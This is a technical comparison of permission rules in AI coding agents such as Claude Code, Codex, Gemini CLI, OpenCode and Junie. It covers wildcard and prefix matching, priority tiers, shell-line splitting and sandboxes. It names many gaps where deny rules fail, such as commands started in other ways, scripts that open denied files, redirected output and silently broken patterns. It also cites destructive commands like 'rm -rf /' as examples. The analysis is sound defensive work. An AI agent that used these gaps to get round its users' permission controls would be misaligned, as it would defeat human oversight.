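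### Web domains

Rules for WebFetch, the tool that reads web pages, match the domain in a page's address:

| Rule | Matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | `example.com` | `api.example.com` |
| `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)` | `api.example.com`, `a.b.example.com` | `example.com` |
| `WebFetch(domain:example.*)` | `example.org` | `example.evil.com` |

In command rules, `Bash(ls *)` also matches a plain `ls`, but in domain rules, `*.example.com` does not match `example.com`. Covering a site and all its subdomains therefore takes two rules. Forgetting one in an allow list only causes an extra permission prompt, but forgetting one in a deny list leaves either the main site or its subdomains unblocked.

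A `*.` at the start of a domain can match any number of dot-separated parts. Anywhere else, a `*` cannot match across a dot, unless it is the whole pattern. Without this limit, `example.*` would match `example.evil.com`, a subdomain that the owner of `evil.com` can create. Anthropic says the limit keeps a trailing wildcard from matching domains that an attacker could register, but it can do so only partly. `example.*` still matches `example` under every one-part ending, and different people may own `example.com` and `example.org`, so it is safer to list the domains. The pattern also misses `example.co.uk`, because the wildcard would have to cross a dot.

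When a WebFetch rule names a domain, Claude Code also adds that domain to the list its sandbox uses to control network access for shell commands. Both `WebFetch` and `WebFetch(domain:*)` allow the tool to fetch any page, but only the `domain:` form changes the sandbox's list. The bare `WebFetch` rule lets the agent read any page without also giving shell commands open network access.

### Rules saved from a prompt

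When Claude Code asks permission to run a project's tests with `npm test`, one option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing it creates a rule that allows `npm test` with any arguments. The user can see this pattern before accepting it.

In January 2026, Anthropic changed the button label in its VS Code extension from "don't ask again" to descriptions such as "Yes, allow npm for this project". Since August 18, the option has always matched what the approval would cover, and Claude Code omits the option if it can't display the full contents. GitLab's short-lived pattern approval had the opposite problem, because its button described a broader permission than it granted.

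Claude Code saves rules for commands and web domains in a settings file, usually at the root of the project, and the rules apply to every later session in that project. Approvals of file changes end with the session. Saved command rules spare the user far more prompts than GitLab's exact approvals do, but a rule accepted in a hurry stays in effect until someone removes it. The `/permissions` command lists all current rules and the file each one comes from, so users can check for old ones.

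### What text rules can't enforce

A command rule matches the text of a command rather than its effect. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict arguments fragile and gives the example of `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which is meant to let `curl` fetch only GitHub addresses. The rule misses commands that put an option before the address or use `https`. By the boundary rule for a trailing wildcard, it should also miss nearly every page on GitHub, because it requires a space right after the slash. After that space, the `*` accepts any arguments, including ones unrelated to GitHub.

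Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and allowing `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` instead. The domain rule is much more reliable because Claude Code checks the domain itself rather than the text of a shell command. The deny rule covers the way the agent usually writes the command, but the agent can start the same program in other ways. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary", and Docker gives a similar warning about its own permissions.

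In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 real denylists for Claude Code and two other coding agents. Among the lists meant to block a given type of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% missed at least one command that performs it, depending on the type.

File rules are limited too. A deny rule for a password file blocks Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

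A sandbox does stop the script, because its limits on files and servers also apply to every program that a shell command starts. But the sandbox covers only shell commands, while permission rules cover all kinds of tools, so Anthropic recommends using both.

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking, even if the user has an ask rule for the whole Bash tool. A narrower ask rule, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers a prompt. This is sensible because a sandbox can limit which servers a command contacts, but only the user can decide whether to publish a particular set of changes.

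## Codex: prefixes counted in words

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies mainly on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs commands without asking by default as long as they write only inside the project's workspace and don't use the network. Rules specify which commands can go beyond those limits. Each rule lists the first words of a command, and Codex compares whole words, so a rule for `ls` doesn't match `lsof` but does match `ls` followed by any other words.

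### How a prefix rule matches

OpenAI's *Rules* explains the format with a rule for the command `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request (a proposed change to a project) using GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. The rule's pattern is `["gh", "pr", "view"]`.

Codex treats a command as a list of arguments, which is also how the operating system receives it. A rule matches if every element of its pattern equals the argument in the same position, regardless of any arguments that follow.

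| Command | First three arguments | Match |
|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | `gh`, `pr`, `view` | yes |
| `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` | `gh`, `pr`, `view` | yes |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | `gh`, `pr`, `--repo` | no |

The last command also displays a pull request, but it doesn't match the pattern because it has `--repo` where the pattern has `view`. As a result, a rule that allows `gh pr view` doesn't spare the user a prompt for this command, and a rule that forbids `gh pr view` doesn't block it.

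An element can also be a set of alternatives. `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` matches commands that begin with `gh pr view` or `gh pr list`. In general, a pattern is a sequence of sets *P*₁, …, *P*ₖ, where a single word counts as a set of one. *M(p)* contains every command *c*₁ … *c*ₙ with *n* ≥ *k* and *c*ᵢ in *P*ᵢ for each *i* from 1 to *k*. The pattern `["npm", ["i", "install"], ["--legacy-peer-deps", "--no-save"]]`, from OpenAI's tests, covers 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 prefixes.

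Codex compares whole words, so the prefix `tail` doesn't match `tailscale`, as it would if Codex compared characters. Rule authors therefore don't have to remember to put a space before a wildcard to prevent such matches, as they do in Claude Code.

However, the format doesn't limit later arguments. A rule that allows `["find"]` for file searches also matches `find build -type f -delete`, which deletes the files it finds. A second, stricter rule can't reliably exclude the deletion, because prefix rules only test fixed positions and `-delete` has no fixed position. Claude Code makes a special case of `find` for this reason. Codex also has no exact match, because a rule can't mark the end of a command. A rule that allows `["npm", "test"]` always allows `npm test` with extra arguments.

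A prefix rule depends most on the command's first word, which can change with how the program is started. Claude Code removes a few harmless wrappers before it checks a command against its rules, so `Bash(npm test *)` also matches `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. OpenAI describes no such step for Codex, so a rule for `npm test` would presumably not match that command.

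A rule for `git` can also miss the program's full path, `/usr/bin/git`. In *execpolicy*, a change to Codex's code, Bolin prepared a fix that lets a rule for the short name cover the full path. This matching is optional, according to OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy*, the notes for the part of Codex that checks rules. Rule authors can list the paths that count as `git`. Without a list, any full path to a program named `git` counts, even if it is a different program.

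### What the three decisions do

Codex names its decisions `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, which correspond to allow, ask and deny. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, as Claude Code does. Administrators can enforce restrictive rules across an organisation, and a user's allow rules can't override them.

In Codex, unlike in the products described so far, `allow` runs a command outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt. Under the default settings, Codex can already run a Python script inside the workspace without asking, so a rule that allows `["python3"]` adds little convenience for ordinary scripts. It mainly gives every Python program access to the network and to files elsewhere on the machine. A command such as `gh pr view` needs the network, so the purpose of allowing it is to let it run outside the sandbox.

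`allow` is also the default. Suppose an author writes this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    justification = "Check with me before publishing changes",
)
```

The rule lets Codex push without asking for approval. `justification` is only an explanation that Codex may show in a prompt or a refusal, and the missing `decision` field counts as `allow`. This seems a poor default for a permission system, because leaving the field out produces the most permissive rule. It is safer to write out the decision in every rule.

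Approval requests from a `prompt` rule don't always go to a person. Users can send eligible requests to a reviewer agent, a second model that approves or rejects them. They can also have Codex reject all prompts that come from rules, which in effect turns `prompt` into `forbidden`. That setting suits an agent that works unattended.

This may explain the one visible addition to the rules since May 2026. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists version 0.167.0 on November 5 with new documentation for "prompt-user command rules that require fresh human approval". The name suggests that a reviewer agent can't give this approval on the user's behalf. OpenAI's guide to rules lists only the three older decisions, and it includes every field that OpenAI used in its own rules in May. The format changed more before May. The version history in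 OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy* (2026) records the `justification` field in January and saved network approvals in February. OpenAI still labels the rules experimental, so anyone who writes them should check them again after an upgrade.

### Tests written into the rule

A rule can include examples of commands that it should match and commands that it shouldn't. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, before the rule takes effect. Suppose an author wants Codex to read pull requests without asking, and begins with this rule:

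```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = [
        "gh pr view 7888",
        "gh pr list",
    ],
    not_match = [
        "gh pr merge 7888",
    ],
)
```

`gh pr merge` accepts a proposed change into the project, so it isn't read-only. It begins with `gh` and `pr`, so the pattern matches it and the `not_match` example fails. The author can make all three examples pass by changing the pattern to `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`.

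The same examples also catch a smaller mistake. If the author leaves out the inner brackets and writes `["gh", "pr", "view", "list"]`, the pattern requires all four words in a row, and both `match` examples fail. Without the examples, the author would get prompts for `gh pr view 7888` and might blame Codex.

Someone who thinks to test `gh pr merge` may well notice that `["gh", "pr"]` is too broad without running the test. The examples are probably more useful months later, when a colleague who has forgotten why the pattern had a third element shortens it to get rid of a prompt.

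An inline example tests only the rule that contains it. If `gh pr merge 7888` passes as a `not_match` example, another rule in another file may still allow the command. OpenAI provides a separate command for testing whole files:

```shell
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  -- gh pr merge 7888
```

The output lists every matching rule and the strictest decision among them. If no rule matches, the list is empty and the output contains no decision, so the sandbox and approval settings determine how the command is handled. An author can name several rule files at once to see how they combine.

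### Several commands on one line

A prefix rule restricts only the start of a line, and in a shell the rest of the line can contain another command. OpenAI's example is `git add . && rm -rf /`, which prepares files to be saved in the project's history and then tries to delete everything on the disk. If a program compared only the opening words, a rule that allows `git add` would also allow the deletion.

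Agents often pass a line to a shell such as `bash`, so Codex receives a list of arguments like `["bash", "-lc", "git add . && rm -rf /"]`. The whole script is a single argument and the first word is `bash`, so a rule for `git add` wouldn't match even if the script contained only that command. A rule allowing `bash` would remove the prompts, but it would also allow every script. Codex therefore has to split the script into its commands for the rules to be both useful and safe.

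Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by the shell operators `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then checks each command and applies the strictest result to the whole line. In the example, the rule for `git add` covers only the first command, so Codex doesn't automatically allow the line.

Codex doesn't split a script that contains anything more complicated, such as sending output to a file, setting or reading a variable, using a file wildcard such as `*.py`, inserting one command's output into another, or a loop. Instead, it compares the rules with `bash`, `-lc` and the full script as one call. For example, when the agent passes the command through `bash`, a rule that allows `git add` matches `git add main.py` but not `git add *.py`.

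OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules because the worst result is an extra prompt. But it weakens stricter rules. For example, a rule that forbids `git push` doesn't match a script that pushes and saves the output to a file. Under the default settings, the push still can't reach the network without approval from the user or the reviewer agent, but it is no longer blocked outright. If the user has also allowed `bash`, however, that rule matches the unsplit script, and Codex runs it outside the sandbox.

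Claude Code handles more kinds of script. Anthropic lists seven separators, including line breaks and `&`, which starts a command in the background. As in Codex, every part must have permission before the line runs without a prompt. Deny and ask rules, however, also look inside the structures that Codex leaves whole, such as loops and inserted commands, and one matching part is enough to trigger them. Suppose a rule file allows `npm test` and asks before `git push`, and the agent runs each line through `bash`:

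| Shell line | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test && git push` | splits the line and asks | splits the line and asks |
| `npm test > results.txt` | the allow rule doesn't match | the allow rule matches, and file rules decide about `results.txt` |
| `echo "$(git push)"` | the ask rule doesn't match | asks |

Claude Code's approach protects stricter rules better, but it depends on a more complicated parser. When Claude Code can't parse a line, such as `npm test &&` with nothing after it, it doesn't split the line for allow rules, so `Bash(npm *)` doesn't approve it.

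Splitting also affects what a saved approval covers. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because it already treats `git status` as read-only. The agent can then run `npm test` after a different harmless command without prompting the user. A single rule for the whole line would apply only when the agent repeated that line.

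Two commands that are harmless on their own can be risky together. Claude Code treats changing folders with `cd` and reading a project's history with `git` as read-only, but running `git` in a new folder can start scripts stored there. Claude Code therefore asks before running the two together if `cd` leads to a different folder.

Codex treats `bash`, `zsh` and `sh` scripts specially, but OpenAI's guide doesn't mention PowerShell, the usual shell on Windows. xoofee (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows*, reports that an ordinary rule for five `git` subcommands didn't work there, and neither did a rule that named PowerShell, its `-Command` option and `git commit`. The second rule may have failed because PowerShell received the whole command as a single argument. The element `git commit` would then have to equal that entire argument, so the rule wouldn't match any commit with a message.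 This was one user's test of one version. `codex execpolicy check` might not reveal such a problem, because the user types in the command without the wrapper that Codex may add.

### The rules OpenAI uses and the rules Codex suggests

On May 8, OpenAI (2026) published some of the settings it uses for Codex internally, including two rules:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
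    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI.",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging.",
)
```

`kubectl` controls Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Both rules specify a subcommand that only displays information. These commands need network access, and an engineer may run them dozens of times a day, so the rules remove many prompts without letting arbitrary programs run outside the sandbox.

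The `kubectl` rule can still expose sensitive data, even though the command is read-only. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets, and `kubectl get secrets` matches the rule, though the agent can read only what the engineer's own account can read. An author could add a `prompt` rule for `["kubectl", "get", "secrets"]`, which would override the allow rule but miss the same request with an option before `secrets`. Limiting what the account can read would be more reliable.

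Users can write such rules themselves or save ones the model proposes. When Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, the model can suggest a prefix for the user to save for future sessions. OpenAI instructs the model to choose a prefix that covers similar requests but isn't too broad, and to rarely use the entire command. It also tells the model to avoid `python3` alone, and never to propose a prefix for destructive commands such as `rm` or for commands with a block of text attached as input.

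In addition to these instructions, OpenAI's code change *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)* added a list of prefixes that Codex won't suggest, including `python`, `bash`, `sh` and a bare `git`. The list affects only suggestions, so existing rules keep working and users can still write these prefixes by hand.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals turned off. The paper attributes such rules to frustration with approval prompts. Lack of information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since these users worked at the company that makes Codex.

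### Hosts

For network access, Codex matches the name of the host, meaning the server a program tries to reach. These patterns are not prefixes:

| Pattern | `example.com` | `api.example.com` |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | yes | no |
| `*.example.com` | no | yes |
| `**.example.com` | yes | yes |
| `*` | yes | yes |

`*.example.com` works as it does in Claude Code. Codex also adds `**.example.com`, which covers a site and its subdomains in one rule. The difference between one asterisk and two is easy to overlook in review.

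A deny rule always overrides an allow rule. `*` is valid only in allow rules, but an author can block everything by leaving the list of allowed hosts empty. These host rules only limit network access once the user has enabled it.

Before Codex permits a connection, it looks up the host's address. If the address belongs to the user's own machine or a private network, Codex blocks the connection, even when the host name is on the allowlist. To permit such a connection, the allowlist's author has to list the address exactly or turn on local access separately. OpenAI says the lookup reduces the risk from host names that switch to a private address but can't eliminate it.

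OpenAI's May settings allow `*.openai.com` and Microsoft's login server but deny `pastebin.com`, a site for sharing text. If the same matching applies to those settings, the deny rule covers only that exact host, so a subdomain would count as unfamiliar and need approval. `**.pastebin.com` would block the host and its subdomains.

Approvals that users save from a network prompt are narrower. Codex stores each one as a `network_rule`, which OpenAI limits to an exact host. A user who approves `api.example.com` gets another prompt for `files.example.com`. To cover both, the user has to write a wildcard in the network settings.

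## Gemini CLI: numbered priorities

In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, each rule has a number, and the matching rule with the highest number applies. An author can therefore forbid a group of commands and still permit one of them. Claude Code and Codex don't allow such exceptions because they apply the strictest matching rule. The drawback of Gemini CLI's approach is that a rule with too low a number may have no effect, even if its pattern is correct.

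### How a command rule matches

Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, the guide to these rules, begins with one that blocks a command for deleting whole folders. The format is TOML, which many programs use for settings:

```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "rm -rf"
decision = "deny"
priority = 100
```

`toolName` selects the tool that runs shell commands, and `commandPrefix` is the text a command must start with to match. `decision` can be `allow`, `deny` or `ask_user`, and `priority` can be any number from 0 to 999. A rule can list several prefixes.

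A rule can have a `commandRegex` instead of a prefix. This is a regular expression, a pattern that can describe alternatives and repetition. For example, `git (commit|push)` matches commands that begin with `git commit` or `git push`.

Both fields are shorthands for a third, `argsPattern`, which applies a regular expression to all the arguments of a call. Gemini CLI writes the arguments as JSON, so `git status` becomes `{"command":"git status"}`, and then searches that text for a match. A single function in the code from Google (2025) converts both fields into `argsPattern` expressions.

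Anyone writing a regular expression has to account for the JSON, which people writing prefixes can mostly ignore. The `^` normally marks the start of the text, which here is a brace, so `^git` never matches. An early version of Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* nevertheless used `^git (commit|push)` as its sample, right below a comment explaining that `^` refers to the JSON. The current version leaves out the `^` and advises against it.

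According to the guide, a `commandPrefix` matches if the command starts with the given string. Taken literally, `git` would then match `gitk`, a separate program for viewing a project's history. But the developers' notes on a bug fix show that the code also checks for a boundary. The character after the prefix has to be whitespace or a quotation mark, and the quotation mark that ends the command in the JSON counts:

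| Command | `commandPrefix = "git"` |
|---|---|
| `git` | yes |
| `git status` | yes |
| `gitk` | no |

A prefix in Gemini CLI therefore ends at a word boundary, much as in Codex, though the guide doesn't mention this. Gemini CLI's developers later proposed another change to the code that builds these expressions, so anyone who relies on the boundary should test it after an upgrade.

The guide describes no such boundary for regular expressions. Its sample `argsPattern`, `"command":"(git|npm)`, would match `gitk`, and `git (commit|push)` would match `git commit-tree`, a different `git` command. Anyone who needs a boundary has to write it into the expression.

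Even if an allow rule matches, Gemini CLI asks before running a command that redirects its input or output, as in `npm test > results.txt`. Adding `allowRedirection = true` to the rule removes that prompt. Unlike Claude Code's file rules, this setting can't limit which files the command may write to.

### A deny rule that never matched

The bug fix addressed issue 20355 in Gemini CLI's public repository. A user who wanted to stop the agent from deleting branches could write a deny rule with `commandPrefix = "git branch -d "`, ending in a space so that any branch name could follow. The expression that Gemini CLI built from this prefix didn't match the JSON text, so the rule never applied, even though it looked correct and produced no error.

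Ending a prefix with a space is reasonable. Claude Code users do it to keep `ls` from matching `lsof`, and an older version of Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* used `commandPrefix = "git "` in its sample rule for asking before every `git` command. If the bug affected that rule, few people would have noticed, because Gemini CLI asks before shell commands by default and the prompt would have appeared anyway.

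The same prompt appears when a deny rule fails, except in `yolo` mode, where a built-in rule allows every tool. The failed rule would not have protected a user who wrote it to make `yolo` mode safer.

The developers' fix corrects the expression and skips the boundary check when a prefix already ends in a space. Authors can also avoid the problem by leaving out the final space, as the current guide does.

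The guide tells readers to test the rule in its opening example by asking Gemini CLI to run `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the disk. This is unsafe because deny rules have failed silently before. A safer test of the same prefix is to ask the agent to delete an empty test folder with `rm -rf`.

A misspelled tool name can also produce a rule that matches nothing. Version 0.33.0, from March 2026, added a check on tool names in policy files, according to a copy of the release notes on NewReleases. Such a check can't detect a valid pattern that misses the commands its author intended, and Codex's inline examples are better suited to catching that mistake.

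### Tiers and the priority formula

Rules come from five sources, which Gemini CLI calls tiers. Each tier has a base number, and Gemini CLI combines it with the number in the rule:

`final_priority = tier_base + (toml_priority / 1000)`

A user's rule with priority 100 gets a final priority of 4 + 0.100 = 4.100. An administrator's rule with priority 20 gets 5 + 0.020 = 5.020, so it overrides the user's rule despite its lower number. A rule's number can't exceed 999, so the highest possible user priority is 4.999, below the lowest administrator priority of 5.000. A rule in a higher tier therefore always takes precedence, and the rules' own numbers matter only within a tier.

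The guide's worked examples give different results because they use different bases:

| Rule | Documented base | Final priority | Result in the guide's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 50 | 1 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| Workspace, 10 | 3 | 3.010 | 2.010 |
| User, 100 | 4 | 4.100 | 3.100 |
| Administrator, 20 | 5 | 5.020 | 4.020 |

The examples are probably left over from before Google added the extension tier, which has base 2 and contains rules from add-ons. The early version of the guide had only three tiers, with users at 2 and administrators at 3. The outdated figures put the rules in the same order, but they could confuse someone trying to work out why a rule lost.

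Gemini CLI's tiers give administrators more control than Claude Code does, and give users less. In Claude Code, users can always add deny rules stricter than their organisation's policy. In Gemini CLI, if an administrator allows `git` and a user denies `git push`, the push runs without a prompt, because no user rule can outrank an administrator's. Administrators should therefore be especially careful with broad allow rules.

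On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores policies in the standard administrator policy folder unless the root account owns the folder and no other user can write to it. This prevents users from giving their own rules the highest rank, but one wrong ownership or permission setting also disables the organisation's rules on that machine. Administrators can load policies from other places, but Gemini CLI doesn't check who owns those files and ignores them if the standard folder already contains a policy file.

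### One conflict, numbered three ways

Suppose a user wants Gemini CLI to ask before running `git` commands but to run `git status`, which only displays the state of a project, without asking:

```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "git"
decision = "ask_user"
priority = 100

[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "git status"
decision = "allow"
priority = 200
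```

Gemini CLI checks the rules from the highest priority down and stops at the first match. For `git status`, it reaches the allow rule first and runs the command. For `git push`, the allow rule doesn't match, so the ask rule decides. The result depends entirely on the two numbers:

| Numbers | `git status` | `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at 100, allow at 200 | runs | prompts |
| Ask at 200, allow at 100 | prompts | prompts |
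| Both at 100 | not documented | prompts |

A rule with the pattern *p* applies to the calls in *M(p)* that no higher-numbered rule matches. In the second row, the ask rule for `git` matches every `git status` command, so the allow rule never applies.

The guide gives no tie-break for the third row. If Gemini CLI keeps rules with equal priority in loading order, the ask rule would win because it comes first in the file. But it combines all the policy files in a folder, so the loading order could also depend on the file names. Giving overlapping rules different numbers when their decisions differ avoids this uncertainty.

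### What the numbers make possible

With numbered priorities, an author can write the exception that Claude Code and Docker Agent can't express, by denying `aws` at 100 and allowing `aws s3 ls` at 200. Every other command that begins with `aws` stays blocked. Exceptions can also have exceptions. If the author instead allows all of `aws s3` at 200, a deny rule for `aws s3 rm` at 300 blocks the subcommand that deletes stored files.

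An author can also use priority numbers to reproduce the other products' orders within a tier. If deny rules have the highest numbers, followed by ask rules and then allow rules, the strictest decision wins, as in Claude Code. Moving the allow rules above the ask rules, but still below the deny rules, gives Docker Agent's order.

Exceptions are harder to write when a rule denies a whole tool. Suppose an author denies `run_shell_command` at priority 100 and allows `git status` at priority 200. Gemini CLI hides a tool from the model when a rule denies it regardless of its arguments. According to code comments from Google (2025), it uses rules without an argument pattern to determine which tools to hide. The allow rule for `git status` has an argument pattern, so it may not keep the tool visible, and the model can't call a hidden tool. The author could instead deny every command with `commandRegex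 = ".*"`, which has an argument pattern and so shouldn't hide the tool.

When Gemini CLI runs unattended, it treats `ask_user` as `deny`. The two `git` rules above then let the agent run `git status` but block all other `git` commands, which suits an overnight job. Users who want different rules for unattended runs can set the `interactive` field to limit a rule to runs with or without a person present.

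### What the numbers cost

If a policy allows `git` at priority 200 and denies `git push` at priority 100, Gemini CLI runs `git push` without a prompt. The allow rule applies because its priority is higher, even though the deny rule is narrower and stricter.

A deny rule whose priority number is too low is as easy to overlook as one whose pattern is too narrow. Claude Code warns users about rules that can never take effect, but Gemini CLI's guide describes no such warning.

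The risk grows with the number of rules. If someone adds an ask rule for `git` at priority 500 in a new file, it overrides the exception for `git status` at priority 200 in an old one. To choose a number safely, an author has to know every overlapping rule in the same tier. A fixed convention helps, such as 100 to 299 for broad rules, 300 to 599 for exceptions and 900 or above for commands that must never run.

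The exceptions are probably worth this trouble for a single user with a dozen rules. In an organisation, a higher tier's rules always override a lower tier's, but administrators still have to number their own rules correctly. Claude Code's fixed order is safer for a short list of absolute prohibitions, because nobody has to remember to update a number.

### Saved approvals

Users can also create rules by choosing "Allow for all future sessions" in a permission prompt. Since version 0.38.0, released on April 14, 2026, the saved rule has depended on the user's mode at the time of approval, according to the release notes from Gemini CLI (2026). The modes, from strictest to most permissive, are `plan` (meant for read-only research), `default`, `autoEdit` and `yolo`. A saved approval applies in the mode where the user gave it and in all more permissive ones, so an approval from `default` mode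 has no effect in `plan` mode.

Rules that users write by hand apply in every mode unless they have a `modes` field. An allow rule meant for everyday editing can therefore also apply in `plan` mode, where the user may expect the agent only to read.

### Workspace rules and Gemini CLI's successor

Gemini CLI's release notes announced project-level policies in version 0.31.0, on February 27, 2026. These policies belong to the workspace tier, and a team could use them to share one set of rules with everyone on a project. But the current guide warns that policy files in a project's folder have no effect because the workspace tier doesn't work. A team that relied on the announcement may have deny rules there that block nothing. For now, the guide recommends user or administrator policies.

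Even if the tier worked, it would protect a project less than Claude Code's project rules do. A project's deny rule for `npm publish` with priority 999 would have a final priority of 3.999, while a user's allow rule for `npm` with priority 0 would have 4.000. The user's rule would win, and the agent could publish the package without asking. But an unfamiliar project couldn't use its allow rules to override a user's deny rules.

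Google still updates Gemini CLI. According to Gemini CLI's *Latest stable release* (2026), version 0.64.0 came out on October 13. But on June 18, Google replaced it with Antigravity CLI for free-tier users and Google One subscribers. Google also directs anyone who wants to use its Gemini 4 Argon model to Antigravity.

In *Antigravity CLI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains about the successor's permission prompt. When the agent wanted to run `npm run test`, the prompt offered to allow `npm run` for the session or permanently, but the user wanted to allow only `npm run test`. Allowing `npm run` is riskier because it can start any script that a project defines, including one that publishes the project or deletes its files. The post is one user's report, and Google may have changed the prompt since.

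## OpenCode and Junie: rule order decides

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and Junie, a coding agent from the software company JetBrains, use rule order instead of priority numbers to handle exceptions. When several rules match a command, OpenCode applies the last one and Junie applies the first. Given the same two rules in the same order, one product may therefore run a command while the other prompts for approval. OpenCode also changed how it resolves conflicts between rules around the start of 2026, so a rule file from 2025 may now allow a command that it used to block.

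### How OpenCode matches a call

OpenCode's *Permissions*, the guide to version 2, begins with four rules for shell commands, in this order:

| Position | Pattern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `*` | ask |
| 2 | `git status *` | allow |
| 3 | `git diff *` | allow |
| 4 | `git push *` | deny |

Each rule in the configuration file has three fields. `action` is the kind of tool call (here `shell`), `resource` is the pattern for what the call acts on, such as a command or a file path, and `effect` is the decision. `git push origin main` matches both the ask and deny rules, and OpenCode blocks it because the deny rule comes later. `npm test` matches only the ask rule, so OpenCode prompts the user. If the ask rule were at the end, it would be the last match for every command, and OpenCode would prompt for both `git status` and `git push`.

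In a pattern, `*` matches any text, including slashes, and `?` matches exactly one character. Every other character matches only itself, and the pattern must match the whole value. A pattern that ends in a space and `*` also matches the command with nothing after it, as in Claude Code.

| Pattern | Matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | `git status` | `git status --short` |
| `git status *` | `git status`, `git status --short` | `git stash` |
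| `notes?.md` | `notes1.md` | `notes12.md` |
| `packages/docs/*.mdx` | `packages/docs/intro.mdx`, `packages/docs/api/v2/intro.mdx` | `packages/docs/intro.md` |

The last pattern may surprise people used to tools where `*` stops at a slash. Allowing edits only in the top folder requires a later rule, such as an ask rule for `packages/docs/*/*`.

One call can involve several resources, as when a patch changes three files or a shell line joins two commands. OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each resource, then applies the strictest result to the whole call. If it can't safely analyse a shell line, it returns an error instead of running the line. According to an earlier edition of *Permissions*, version 2 still compared its rules with the whole line as raw text in July 2026, so a trailing wildcard could also match other commands joined to that line.

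### One list from several sources

OpenCode joins all the rules that apply to an agent into one list, in this order:

1. a base policy, which allows everything but asks before reading most `.env` files
2. the policy of a built-in agent, such as `plan`, which may edit only its own plan files
3. general rules from the configuration files, starting with the file that has the lowest priority
4. rules that someone wrote for one particular agent

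The base policy already allows every command, so adding only an allow rule for `git status *` restricts nothing. In OpenCode's sample, the ask rule at the top creates the prompts.

A broad rule can also cancel a default protection. One sample in the guide allows reading `*` and then denies `secrets/*`. Both rules come after the base policy, so the allow rule also removes the default prompt for `.env` files. Another sample allows `*` and denies `*.env`, which blocks `.env` but misses `.env.local`, a file that would trigger a prompt under the base policy. In both samples, the allow rule's only effect is to remove default prompts, so more files would be protected without it.

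A general rule can override a built-in agent's restrictions in the same way. If a user adds a general rule that allows edits to `packages/docs/*.mdx`, it comes after the `plan` agent's policy, and `plan` can then edit those files too. Placing the rule under the `build` agent avoids this.

A project's file also seems to rank above the user's own, because OpenCode presents a separate mechanism as the way to block "a command that a repository would allow". If so, an unfamiliar project could reverse a user's deny rule by adding an allow rule. Claude Code prevents this by checking deny rules first, and Gemini CLI prevents it by ranking users' rules above projects' rules.

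A deny rule for one agent doesn't apply to the custom subagents it launches, because each subagent follows its own permissions. A deny rule meant for every agent belongs in the general rules.

### Saved approvals and policies

When a user chooses "Allow always" in a prompt, OpenCode saves an allow rule for the project. This rule can override an ask rule but never a deny rule from the configuration. OpenCode makes this exception to its usual order, in which the last matching rule applies, because otherwise one click could override any deny rule.

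The scope of these approvals has changed several times. According to OpenCode's older permissions guide, version 1 approvals last for one session and typically cover a command prefix, such as `git status*`. In July, version 2 saved only the exact command but kept it for later sessions in the project. Version 2 now saves a pattern such as `git status *`, also for the project, so a user who learned the July behaviour may approve more than they expect.

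OpenCode also has separate policies, which can prohibit actions regardless of rule order. It applies them after all rules and saved approvals, and they can change an allow or ask decision to deny but can't grant access. OpenCode's example blocks `sudo *`, which covers commands run with another user's rights. A user could also block `git push *`, and no later allow rule would override the policy.

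### Junie applies the first match

JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* describes the rules for Junie CLI, the terminal version of the agent. Each rule has either a `prefix` or a `pattern`, and an action, which can be `allow` or `ask` but not deny. For shell commands, a prefix normally matches whole words, as in Codex, so `git` covers `git push` but not the separate program `git-annex`. In a pattern, `*` matches any text without a slash, and `**` matches any text, including slashes.

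JetBrains explains the order with two rules:

```json
{
  "rules": [
    { "pattern": "npm install *", "action": "ask" },
    { "prefix": "npm", "action": "allow" }
  ]
}
```

Junie reads the list from the top and applies the first rule that matches. If the agent requests `npm install express`, Junie reaches the ask rule first and prompts the user. `npm test` matches only the allow rule, so it runs. OpenCode applies the last matching rule instead. With the same list, it would run both commands, because the allow rule comes last and matches every `npm` command.

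| Order of the two rules | Method | `npm install express` | `npm test` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then allow | first match | prompts | runs |
| Ask, then allow | last match | runs | runs |
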